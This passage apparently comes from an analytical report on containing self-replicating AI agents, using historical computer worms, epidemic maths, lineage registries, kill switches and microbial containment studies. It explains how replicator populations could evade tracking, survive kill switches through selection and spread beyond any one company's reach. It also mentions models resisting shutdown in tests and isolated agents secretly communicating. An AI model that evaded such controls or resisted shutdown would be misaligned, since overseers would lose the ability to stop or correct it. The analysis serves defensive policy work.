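| Mirai, August 2016 | Doubled every 75 minutes | About 600,000 | Too few vulnerable devices, and rival versions | Many descendants of the published code |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Hours | More than 200,000 | An accidental kill switch | Still spreading in isolated networks in 2026 |
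| Kimwolf, 2025 | Months | More than 2 million | Companies closed its main route | Boxes that are still easy to take over |

The sizes of these outbreaks are rough estimates because researchers count internet addresses, and providers often give the same machine a new one, so one machine can be counted several times. In the first half of August 2001, researchers saw Code Red coming from two million addresses, but never from more than 143,000 within ten minutes. Conficker's early figures have this problem too, but they also miss many infected machines. On one day in January 2009, one method of counting found 1.51 million infected addresses and another found 1.27 million, but only about 580,000 were on both lists.

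The table is also biased towards worms that spread widely, because those are the ones that become famous. Moore, Shannon and Brown mention three others, from 1989 and early 2001, whose spread was limited, and many more must have died out before anyone named them. We can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about what happens once R is well above 1, but almost nothing about how often a newly released program gets that far. Halstead and Righetti find that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states were behind the recent major attacks.

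### Which patterns hold up

Many of these outbreaks ended because the worm ran out of machines to infect. Slammer and the first day of Conficker both followed the logistic curve, and Code Red was close to its limit when it reached its built-in stop date. The limit depended on how the worm spread. Conficker's numbers levelled off within a day, then rose again once a new version had other ways to spread. Such a limit is little reassurance about runaway growth if the worm reaches it only after infecting nearly every vulnerable machine, as Slammer did.

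People responded more slowly than the fastest worm, Slammer, spread. It could have doubled more than 420 times in the hour it took many sites to start blocking it, and 17 doublings were enough for it to spread widely. WannaCry was slow enough for one person to stop it the same day. A replicator with the three-day doubling time of the earlier examples would grow by only about 7% in the seven hours that WannaCry spread before it was stopped, so on this comparison AI replicators look manageable.

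Institutions have responded more slowly than Marcus Hutchins did. The Conficker Working Group formed in late January 2009, about 66 days after the worm appeared. In that time, a population that doubles every three days would double 22 times and grow about four-million-fold if nothing limited it. A slow replicator would give defenders plenty of time, but judging by past worms, they might well waste it. Microsoft had published fixes before Code Red, Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry were released, six months before in Slammer's case, but too few owners had installed them.

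Remnants of several worms lasted for years, but not all did. Welchia had an end date, and so did CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that exploited the same vulnerability as Code Red and shut itself down on 1 October 2001. The Morris worm mostly infected machines with attentive administrators, whereas Conficker survived on machines that nobody looked after or that nobody dared to change. Conficker had no intelligence, yet it is a precedent for the second sense of "uncontrollable", a population that stops growing but cannot be eliminated.

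A single action stopped a whole population only when the program's design allowed it. The Xerox researchers had built in a stop message, and WannaCry contained a check that anyone could trigger. Defenders could use Conficker's address list to cut off its author but not to remove the worm, and the author soon changed the design to make blocking the addresses harder. Patching, disconnecting machines and quarantining customers were slower, but they would have worked against any of these worms if enough people had done them.

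### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Ordinary worms can do only what their programmers wrote into them. Each worm in the table had only one or a few ways to enter a machine, so patching a flaw completely protected the machine against entry through that flaw. A worm like the Toronto group's finds its own way into each machine, so one patch would not stop it, and its carrying capacity would not be limited to machines with one particular flaw. Conficker's author took 38 days to release a version with new ways to spread. A capable agent might make such changes itself, on the machine where it needed them, although no experiment has shown a population doing this against active defenders.

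Worms also failed because of errors that no copy could detect or correct. Copies of the first Code Red kept trying addresses that other copies had already tried, and the runaway Xerox worm kept crashing every machine it reached. AI agents can detect that something isn't working and try something else, but they might also introduce new errors. A worm's copies are normally identical, but an agent that rewrites its own instructions could pass on an error that makes its descendants stop copying themselves.

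Cutting Conficker off from its author left millions of machines infected but without instructions. That made the remaining infections tolerable, which probably explains why so few people removed them. The same measure would do much less against a weight-copying replicator, because each copy can keep working with nobody in control. A million remaining copies would be a much bigger problem than the remaining Conficker infections, but owners and governments would also have a much stronger reason to remove them.

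The differences in size and speed favour defenders. The weights of a nine-billion-parameter model are about 48 million times the size of Slammer, and even a replicator that uses a hosted model, at about one megabyte, would be more than 2,600 times Slammer's size. Palisade's agents took about 54 minutes to make each copy, roughly 380 times Slammer's doubling time. Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes was not much shorter, but it included finding targets, whose locations Palisade's agents already had.

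Hardware may matter most for how long a remnant could last. Conficker went unnoticed partly because it used so little of a computer's power and bandwidth. An owner is much more likely to notice a language model running. Old worms survive best on machines that could not run a capable model, such as a refinery's control computer from 2003. An AI population would have to run on newer, more powerful machines, whose owners are more likely to install updates and have security software. Cheap television boxes are an exception, since they are neglected and, in groups, just about powerful enough to run a capable model.

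## When tracking the descendants of an AI would fail to contain them

With lineage monitoring, defenders would record which AI agent copied which, so that after catching one copy they could find and stop its parent, its siblings and its own copies. This would spare them the problem that followed the Xerox worm's escape, when nobody knew the next morning which machines still held a running segment. If the record were complete and defenders could act on it at once, catching one copy would let them stop its whole lineage. An incomplete record might still be enough, but the faster the population grows, the more complete the record must be.

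### What the record would consist of

Tracking an AI's descendants requires an identity for each running agent, a record of its parent, and someone who can read the record and act on it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for identities and parent records. It would give an ID to each "instance" of a system, such as one user's chat session with ChatGPT, because two instances of the same model can behave very differently. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to information such as past incidents, the instances that created this one and the instances it has created.

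Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that creates several sub-agents, each of which makes scam calls through a telephone company that logs the ID of every caller. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and the person who started it. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do the same by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time in this case.

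Existing identifiers are poorly suited to tracking an AI's descendants. A website may issue an access token to a piece of software, but the token works for only one service and does not link a sub-agent to the agent that created it (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*). Internet addresses change, and several users can share one.

The company that runs the model is the obvious candidate to read the record, because everything an agent receives and produces passes through its servers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such a company could combine identifiers with activity logs and automated monitoring. If an agent started running a large number of sub-agents, for instance, the company could pause it until the user confirmed that this was intended. But the paper also notes that "we lack methods for determining when an agent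 has created a sub-agent", and a parent record depends on determining this.

### How much of this exists

Companies and standards bodies have started to build parts of such a system, mostly to help businesses check which agent they are dealing with. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took on TRACE, a specification for hardware-backed evidence about running AI software. In November it took on Agent Name Service, a standard that gives agents verifiable names based on internet domains and uses a public log. Nobody appears to operate a record of descent that covers agents from many organisations.

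*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the closest design to a system for tracking an AI's descendants. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An agent that passed part of a task to another agent would create a delegation record, and identifiers that travel with the task would let an auditor reconstruct the chain from the user to the last sub-agent. The draft is a proposal by two people, and the IETF has not adopted it. The document history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) shows that the IETF declined the first request for a session on the subject in July.

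A session did take place at the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants there were still discussing the basic question of whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. A lineage record has to identify the instance, because if a million copies share one name, the name cannot show which copy made which.

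The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a demonstration project on agent identity. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the plan. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits the first stage to agents inside businesses and excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", which would include an escaped replicator. This restriction is sensible for a first project, but a NIST guide with the same scope would mainly help businesses manage their own agents and would do little to help them find agents from outside.

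### The removal threshold

Suppose defenders remove a share p of all copies before those copies reproduce, and never catch the others. The reproduction number then falls from R to R(1 − p). The population shrinks if the result is below 1, which requires

p > 1 − 1/R

If R is 3, defenders have to catch more than two thirds of copies before they reproduce.

People tracking an AI's descendants will often catch a copy only after it has made successors. Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases that spread before the patient feels ill. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) uses θ for the share of transmission that comes before symptoms, or from people who never develop any. Suppose each case would infect R others on average without isolation. Even if every patient is perfectly isolated at the first symptom, each case still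 infects Rθ others on average, so isolation alone can stop an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R. For an AI population, θ is the share of copying that copies do before anyone notices them.

| R | Share of copies to remove before they reproduce | Share of copying that can come before detection, if defenders then stop every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | More than 33% | Less than 67% |
| 2.5 | More than 60% | Less than 40% |
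| 3 | More than 67% | Less than 33% |
| 10 | More than 90% | Less than 10% |
| 250 | More than 99.6% | Less than 0.4% |

The last row is the earlier worst case of television boxes that nobody cleans. The second row is for a replicator that makes a new copy every four days and runs for ten days unless stopped. If defenders stop every copy they notice, they have to notice each one within four days. If they stop only 75% of the copies they notice, they have to notice each one within two days. If they stop fewer than 60%, even instant detection is not enough to contain the replicator.

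Fraser and colleagues conclude that θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms, matters as much as R, the average number of people each patient infects. For SARS in Hong Kong, they put R at 2 to 4 and θ at less than 11%, so patients isolated perfectly once symptoms appeared would infect fewer than 0.44 others each. For pandemic influenza, they estimate that θ is 30% to 50%. Isolation alone would then fail if R were above 3.3, and might fail at any R above 2. By the same arithmetic, a replicator with an R of 10 is containable if it does only 5% of its copying unnoticed, because each copy would make an average of 0.5 more before it was noticed. With an R of 2 and 60% of copying unnoticed, that average would be 1.2, and the population would keep growing.

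Weight-copying replicators probably have the lower θ, because their large transfers can reveal them. If defenders notice and stop a copy during its first transfer, it leaves no successors. A hosted-model replicator makes no such transfer, so defenders may not notice it until it does something harmful.

Delay in isolating a case has the same effect as late detection. Fraser and colleagues count any time between the first symptom and isolation as part of θ. During the SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, this delay shortened as public announcements urged people to report early. With a replicator, the hours or weeks that defenders spend reaching a machine's owner, or getting a court order in another country, would also count.

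### What tracing adds

Isolation works only on cases that someone has noticed. Contact tracing can also find unnoticed cases because, as *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* explains, the people most likely to be infected without knowing it are the contacts of known cases. Checking them takes far fewer resources than treating a whole population. Tracing worked against smallpox and SARS but failed in the British foot-and-mouth epidemic.

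Contact tracing also worked poorly in early models of COVID-19. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review, describes a model with R above 2.5 in which tracing and isolation stopped the outbreak when less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms. This limit is far stricter than the 40% in the table, which assumes that isolation is immediate and never fails. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that SARS was easier to control than COVID-19 because people with SARS could show symptoms before they became infectious.

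Tracing software should be easier than tracing people during an outbreak, when patients forget whom they met and health workers interview one contact after another. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically. A database could then return a whole family of agents in seconds.

A simple model shows what share of parent-child links the record has to include. Suppose defenders are equally likely to notice each copy on any given day, and R is the average number of copies it makes before they do. Whenever defenders notice a copy, they stop every copy that the record connects to it, directly or through others. A connected group of any size makes R new copies on average before defenders notice one of its members, because a larger group copies faster but is also noticed sooner. If the record includes a share q of all parent-child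 links, an average of R(1 − q) of these new copies have no recorded parent, and each starts a group that defenders don't know about. The population dies out if each group starts fewer than one new group on average, so q has to be above 1 − 1/R.

This is the same as the removal threshold, except that it applies to the share of links recorded in a database instead of the share of copies caught in time. With an R of 3 and a complete record, the average lineage would end after its founder and three copies. With two thirds of the links recorded, it would be on the edge of growth, and with half, each group would leave an average of 1.5 new groups. The result is encouraging for lineage monitoring because recording a link may be much easier than catching a copy before it reproduces. But it holds only if links go missing at random and defenders act immediately and can stop every copy they find.

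### Where the record would break

The missing links would almost certainly not be random. A copy that runs outside the registry is likely to make copies that also run outside it, so a whole branch could be absent. For that branch q is zero, and the branch grows whenever its own R is above 1, even if the registry covers 99% of the world's agents.

Registries are most likely to miss agents that no company runs. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, leaves open how people who run models themselves would obtain IDs. It mentions Let's Encrypt, a free service that automated security certificates for websites, as a possible inspiration. A similar service would suit owners who want to take part. For those who don't, *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that firms renting out computing power could ask large customers what they are running, and that banks and other services could turn away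 agents without an ID. Both measures would hinder a replicator that earns money and rents its machines, but they would have little effect on one that runs on hijacked television boxes.

People looking for a copy may not find it even if it is listed in a registry. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which mean something only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. If one company lists a parent under a local identifier and another lists the child under its own, neither can see the link. Kühlewind and Birkholz would solve this with shared identifiers, but deliberately avoid a central body that combines the records, partly so that nobody has to trust a single observer.

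Governments have not created such a body either. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa says the US government does not yet have a unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents across its own agencies. Finance offers a precedent, because the US regulator of commodity trading collects identifying information on large traders so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. That works within one country and for traders who need a broker, but in Palisade's four-country run, a regulator in any one country would have seen only one machine.

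Seeing all the machines may not be enough to contain the AI either. In August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another, which is evidence that operators can misjudge what they see even on their own systems.

Descendants can also change until they no longer match the record. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that treats an agent's program code as its identity, so that nobody can swap in different code under the same name. This helps customers confirm that they are dealing with the right agent, but a descendant with altered code has a new identity, and nothing in the code itself shows where it came from. The small models in Anthropic's study wrote notes for their successors, so a fingerprint that included the notes would differ in every generation.

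With a looser definition of identity, such as every agent that uses a particular open-weight model, defenders would find huge numbers of legitimate agents. They might also miss the descendants, which can run on a different model from the original. In Palisade's tests, for example, Claude installed a Qwen model, which comes from another developer. Chan and colleagues propose giving a modified system a new identifier with a link to the original. This works only if someone, such as the company making the modification, adds the link.

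Finally, the population may copy itself faster than defenders can act on the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe auditing as "inherently post-hoc", meant to prove afterwards what happened, and they leave real-time enforcement out of their design. This might be good enough for a slow replicator. If the population doubles every three days and defenders need eight hours to act on a list of copies, there will be 8% more copies than the list contains. If it doubles every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulation, which is an upper limit on speed, there will be about 500 times as many copies as the list contains, and only an automated response could keep up.

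Governments could close some of these gaps by requiring every agent to register, but this would greatly reduce privacy. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and allows for a job interview the employer doesn't know about. Anyone who could link that agent's activities across services would learn all of this. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that a few companies supply most of the world's rented computing power, so monitoring those companies' customers would mean monitoring much of society. The paper proposes collecting more data only where the risk is higher. That is a reasonable compromise for ordinary agents, but it leaves gaps in the record, and containing a replicator with an R of 10 requires that no more than a tenth of the links be missing.

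### Why watching single lineages can mislead

If the record is good and defenders keep R at 0.8, every lineage eventually dies out. If copying and removal also happen at random at steady rates, 56% of founders leave no copies at all. An investigator who followed any one lineage would conclude the problem was under control. But if ten new replicators escape in every generation, about 50 copies exist at any time, since each escape leads to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, copies on average. In general, a steady I escapes per generation maintain a population of I/(1 − R).

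If the number of escapes rises by 10% per generation, the population soon does the same, although R never changes.

| Generation | New escapes | Copies in existence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 26 | 97 |
| 25 | 108 | about 400 |
| 50 | about 1,170 | about 4,300 |

This is the standard result for a branching process with immigration, and Cadotte's example of the escaping coding agents relies on the same reasoning.

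Single lineages can also mislead defenders when R is above 1, because many of them die out by chance. At an R of 1.25, each lineage has an 80% chance of dying out, so ten in a row would all disappear about 11% of the time. Defenders who saw this might well believe that their controls worked, even though the next lineage could still grow.

Counting all the copies avoids these mistakes but doesn't show why the population is growing. A population that grows by 10% per generation could have an R of 1.1 and no new escapes, or an R of 0.8 and a rising number of escapes. To stop the growth in the first case, defenders would have to remove a little over 9% more of the copies before they reproduce. In the second, extra removals would not stop it, and defenders would have to find out where the escapes came from.

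A complete lineage record would show whether a population was growing through replication or through new escapes. If escapes rose by 10% per generation and R was 0.8, about 27% of the copies in each generation would be founders (new escapes). If R was 1.1 and there were no new escapes, none would be. But in an incomplete record, a copy whose parent is missing looks just like a founder. If R was really 1.1 and 27% of the parent links were missing, defenders would infer an R of 0.8 and a growing number of escapes. They would then search for the source of escapes that weren't happening while the lineage kept growing.

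## When a kill switch would fail

People use the term "kill switch" for at least four measures, each of which can leave some replicators running. If one action could stop every copy, defenders would not need a record of which copy made which.

### Four kinds of kill switch

| Measure | Copies it reaches | Who can use it | Speed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending access to a hosted model | Those that call that company's model | The company | Seconds | Nothing, or the service for every customer |
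| A stop command built into the agent | Those that receive it and still respond to it | Whoever holds the command | Seconds, or longer for copies that are offline | Almost nothing |
| Turning off rented machines | Both kinds of replicator, on that provider's machines | The cloud provider, sometimes under a court order | Minutes | Other work on the same machines |
| Cutting networks or power | Copies in the affected area | Governments, network operators and power companies | Hours to days if several organisations have to agree | Nearly everything else in the area |

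These speeds are rough, and they exclude the time needed to find the copies and decide to act, which may be much longer. In *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 exercise by the research organisation RAND, participants played US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who was behind the attack, because the answer would shape the international response.

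A company that ends a replicator's access to its AI model stops the replicator from making decisions but does not delete it. The replicator's files stay on the machine it was running on, and it can resume if it gets access to another account or another company's model.

A stop command, like the message that ended the Xerox worm or the check that halted WannaCry, works only if a copy can receive it, still has the code that responds to it, and obeys. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. A criminal who releases a replicator has little reason to include a stop command. The developer of a legitimate agent would want to protect the command with a secret key so that outsiders couldn't use it for sabotage, but somebody would have to keep that key safe and available for years.

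Turning off rented machines stops the copies running on them, whatever model those copies use. It doesn't affect copies on hijacked household devices or a company's own computers, and a population that rents from several providers survives unless they all shut off its machines.

Disconnecting a network stops hosted-model replicators, which need a connection for every decision. Weight-copying replicators keep running on their own machines and can still spread within the local network. A power cut stops both kinds, but their files remain on disk, so some copies may restart when power returns.

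### Copies that no company can cut off

Ending access to the model is the most precise of these measures against a replicator that runs on a hosted model, but one company may serve only part of the population. If nine in ten copies use that company's model and it cuts them all off, the remaining tenth, doubling every three days, can restore the original number in ten days.

A company cannot end access to an open-weight model, because removing the files from its website does not affect existing copies. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) describes the Toronto group's worm, which uses such a model, and calls AI companies' central safety controls "structurally irrelevant" to stopping it.

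Guan and colleagues' worm reached half of its 33-machine test network in about five days, an average of one doubling every 30 hours. The network had no internal barriers, which they call a worst case, but the worm was still slower than traditional ones because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Defenders would therefore have some time to respond, although they would have to find and clean the infected machines themselves.

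### What a few survivors can do

Suppose a kill switch removes 99.9% of a million copies. The remaining 1,000 need about ten doublings to recover, which takes about 30 days if the population doubles every three days. In general, if a share s survives, recovery takes log₂(1/s) doublings. Cutting the number of survivors to a tenth delays recovery by only about ten more days, so recovery would take about 40 days from 100 copies and 60 days from one.

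The survivors might grow more slowly than this because owners are now alert, or faster because the switch has freed machines for them to take.

A delay of 30 days could still be very valuable. If defenders used it to fix enough machines to hold R at 0.8, the 1,000 survivors would make about 4,000 more copies in total and then die out. Defenders might also be able to use the switch again. If they used it every 15 days, the population would grow 32-fold between uses, but each use would cut it to a thousandth of its size, leaving about one copy after the third use.

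This assumes the switch misses copies by chance, for example because their machines were off. Suppose instead that the switch could not reach half of the first 1,000 survivors because of a trait they pass on to their successors, such as running an open-weight model.

| Day of use | Copies left if every miss is by chance | Copies left if half of the first survivors are out of reach and pass this on |
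|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 32 | about 16,000 |
| 30 | 1 | about 512,000 |

Copies that the kill switch can't reach make up 0.05% of the population before its first use and 99.9% after its second, so further uses achieve almost nothing.

### Selection among the copies

The change in the last column is natural selection. It requires only that copies differ, that they pass on their differences, and that these differences affect how many successors they leave.

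Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that it typically favours selfish species over those that are altruistic towards other species. AI agents might therefore persist better if they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. A copy that ignores a stop command for any reason, such as a goal that shutdown would frustrate or a broken file, outlasts one that obeys it.

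In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two settings in which AI could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people control which systems reproduce, as they do with dogs or wheat. In "ecosystem" scenarios, the open environment does the selecting, as it would with an escaped population. The paper warns, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AI escape control. A press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN adds that evolving AI could pass on traits it had acquired and improve by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation. Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be "absolute and complete".

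That condition is stricter than necessary. If even the copies best able to evade the controls have an R below 1, they make up a growing share of a shrinking population and die out with the rest. The danger is that a variant with an R above 1 appears before they do. The 1,000 survivors in the earlier example, with an R of 0.8, make 4,000 more copies before they disappear. If one copy in 10,000 were a variant with an R of 2, the chance of one appearing and founding a lasting population would be about 18%. With 100 survivors, the chance would be about 2%, so the number of copies the switch misses matters a good deal.

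Software need not vary, which is one reason to doubt the comparison with evolution. A computer can copy a file exactly and check the result, so a million copies of a replicator can be identical. Selection then has no inherited differences in the program to act on. A stop command that works on one copy should work on every copy that receives it, and any copies that survive would do so by chance.

How much this helps depends on what the copies inherit besides the original program. In Anthropic's and Palisade's tests, some agents passed on notes or installed a different model from their own. The population would also vary from the start if different people released different replicators. Even identical copies can inherit a location. If copies mostly spread to nearby machines, the descendants of one in a country that ignores shutdown requests will mostly run there too.

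In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry raises a different objection to Müller and colleagues, arguing that today's AI systems are like domesticated animals because people choose which ones to develop and keep. Deceiving someone gives a language model no evolutionary advantage, since its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. Boudry accepts that selection in the wild could eventually produce systems with drives of their own and an instinct for self-preservation, but he thinks this could take millions of rounds of reproduction.

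If each copy took 4.3 days to make a successor, a million generations would take nearly 12,000 years. But selection by a kill switch doesn't require anything as complicated as an instinct to evolve. In the example above, 500 copies were already out of reach, and a single use of the switch raised their share of the population from 0.05% to half. Boudry's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that escaped agents would soon evolve a desire to survive, but little reason to expect a kill switch to keep working.

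Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry adds that arms races in nature rarely end in permanent victory for one side, and that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. If the same held for AI, a self-replicating population would probably persist despite constant removal.

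### Kill switches in engineered microbes

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI copies would escape a kill switch. Biologists have measured this in engineered bacteria and yeast, which they want to be able to remove from a patient or stop from surviving outside a factory. A microbial kill switch is a set of added genes that kills the cell in response to a trigger, such as a chemical or a fall in temperature.

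To test a kill switch in cells, researchers grow a large number of them and expose some to the trigger. The escape frequency is the number of colonies that grow with the trigger divided by the number that grow without it. If no colonies survive the trigger, the test gives only an upper limit on the escape frequency, which depends on how many cells the researchers started with. The US National Institutes of Health recommends an escape frequency of no more than one in 100 million.

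*Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* (Rottinghaus, Ferreiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a kill switch that met this standard in a strain of gut bacteria. In the researchers' first versions, between one cell in 10,000 and one in 100,000 survived. Most of the survivors they examined had a mutation in the same component, so they added three more copies of it, which cut the survival rate to a tenth. Mutations in another component then became the main cause of failure. After the researchers duplicated the function of that component too, fewer than one cell in 400 million survived.

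The researchers later tested an improved switch in mice, putting the trigger in the drinking water. The number of engineered bacteria fell about 10,000-fold in a day. Two days later it was almost back to the level in untreated mice, and all the bacteria they recovered and tested had lost the working switch. This closely resembles the regrowth example, except that the researchers observed this regrowth in an experiment.

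Competition prevented the regrowth. Rottinghaus and colleagues gave other mice an equal mixture of the engineered strain and a nearly identical one without a working kill switch. After 48 hours of treatment, they could no longer detect the engineered strain in the animals' droppings, and after eight days they found a single colony in the gut contents. The competing strain had presumably filled the space where the few escaped mutants would otherwise have multiplied.

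Mutants without the switch can take over even if nobody triggers it. *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* explains that the toxic genes leak a little when the switch is off, which harms the cells. Cells that have lost the switch grow better and come to dominate. A stop command that sometimes went off by mistake would have the same effect on AI copies. If it stopped 5% of copies in each generation before they reproduced, the ratio of copies without the command to copies with it would grow about 170-fold over 100 generations. In the three-day example, this would take a little over a year.

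Experiments in yeast show how much the length of a kill-switch test matters. Lamb, Rosenbach and colleagues (2025) found in *Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies* that most strains with a single set of chromosomes escaped their switch completely. Strains with two sets, and a copy of the switch on each, had escape frequencies of about one in 120,000 for a laboratory strain and one in 28,000 for an industrial one. Earlier studies had judged the same toxin highly effective within 24 hours, but escaped cells began to multiply after about 32 hours in one culture and after 68 in another. Of the seven escaped strains whose genomes the researchers sequenced, three still had an intact switch and had changed elsewhere in the genome. In *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*, a commentary on the study, Bisson (2025) notes that the official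 standard may be arbitrary if the result depends on how long researchers watch, and that an escape rate of zero may be unattainable.

Layered switches have done much better. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* (Foo, Uruthirapathy and colleagues, 2025) describes a switch that destroys a piece of engineered DNA when bacteria leave the warmth of the body. The researchers overlapped the switch with the gene for an antidote to a poison that the cells also make, so many mutations that break the switch also remove the antidote and kill the cell. In the laboratory, this lowered the escape frequency from about one in 100,000 to less than one in ten billion. In bacteria that had passed through mice, the frequency was between one in a million and one in ten million, which was at least 100 times lower than with the original switch in mice but more than 1,000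 times higher than in the laboratory.

Two layers that each miss one copy in 1,000 would together miss only one in a million if they failed independently. But *Reprogramming secretion systems in Klebsiella quasipneumoniae*, a 2026 review, warns against multiplying escape rates from different organisms and tests to predict how a combination will perform. Kill switches for AI are unlikely to fail independently either. An open-weight model running on a hijacked television box is beyond the reach of both model companies and cloud providers, so neither could shut that copy down.

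If a kill switch with an escape frequency of one in 100 million were used on a million AI copies, an average of 0.01 copies would survive. With an R of 2.5 afterwards, the chance of regrowth would be about 0.6%. At an escape frequency of one in a million, the worse end of the layered switch's range in mice, an average of one copy would survive and the chance of regrowth would be about 45%.

A developer could hardly test a stop command for AI to the microbial standard, because biologists can test hundreds of millions of cells at once, while few organisations could run even a million AI agents. If a developer tested the command on 1,000 copies and every one stopped, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of copies would survive. In a population of a million, up to 3,000 copies could survive. Developers can inspect code more easily than biologists can inspect a cell,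 but inspection won't reveal how a language model will respond in every situation.

The parallel with microbes is closest for stop commands, because the other three measures act from outside the copy. Even there, escape would happen differently in software. Bacteria escape through random mutations, which exact copying and checking would largely eliminate in software. But an agent that can edit its own software could make in one step a change that would take bacteria several unlikely mutations. Microbial escape frequencies therefore can't be used as estimates for AI. They are better used as evidence that a switch can pass a short laboratory test and fail within days elsewhere.

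### Options for a global emergency

If narrower measures failed, governments might consider much more destructive ones. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

The most extreme option is to destroy electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated in space. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody can know beforehand how much damage the pulses would do. Ordinary buildings weaken them, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulses could badly damage the power grid, which would hinder the human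 response as well as the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but may not be possible. The US government would need control over nearly all of the largest network providers, most of which are probably abroad. Disabling the system that translates website names into numeric addresses looks more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of its records would keep many sites reachable for about a day, and a capable AI might not need website names. Physically disconnecting the world's networks would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it impossible to finish in time to be useful.

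Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise the removal of existing copies without the internet. Stopping all copying for a week would prevent a roughly fivefold increase in a population that doubles every three days. When connections came back, growth would resume from whatever copies remained. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and much of industry.

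Vermeer also considers releasing other AI programs against the rogue one. These "digital vermin" would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, much as the competing bacteria took up room in the mice. The vermin would have to adapt fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would contain a kill switch to shut them down after the crisis, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against them.

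A "hunter/killer AI" would instead find and delete the rogue copies. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines. However, the program might need so much independence to win that people couldn't control it. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable or effective solution, even if governments accept enormous collateral damage. But Vermeer assumes an AI that can act in the physical world and survive without human maintenance, which is much more powerful than a population of slow copies on television boxes. The assessment also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and anything that would require long negotiations with other countries.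 Vermeer expects coordinated local, regional and national responses to be more promising than one global action, provided that governments and their partners plan them before a crisis.

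## Which growth controls would be needed, and what each must achieve

Most published proposals for limiting a self-replicating population are local, regional or national measures like those Vermeer favoured. They would make escapes rarer, slow copying, leave copies fewer machines to use, or speed up the removal of copies.

The earlier replicator, which makes a new copy every four days and lasts for ten, has an R of 2.5. Defenders could stop its growth by cutting its copying rate by more than 60%, from 25% a day to under 10%, or by raising its removal rate from 10% a day to more than 25%. They could also combine smaller changes. If copying falls to 15% a day, for example, removal only has to exceed 15%.

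Preventing escapes does not change R. While R is below 1, halving the number of escapes halves the number of copies running. At an R of 2.5, each escape has a 60% chance of founding a lasting lineage, so keeping the yearly chance of such a lineage below 10% would require no more than about one escape every six years. Preventing further escapes does not stop a population that is already growing.

### Preventing escapes

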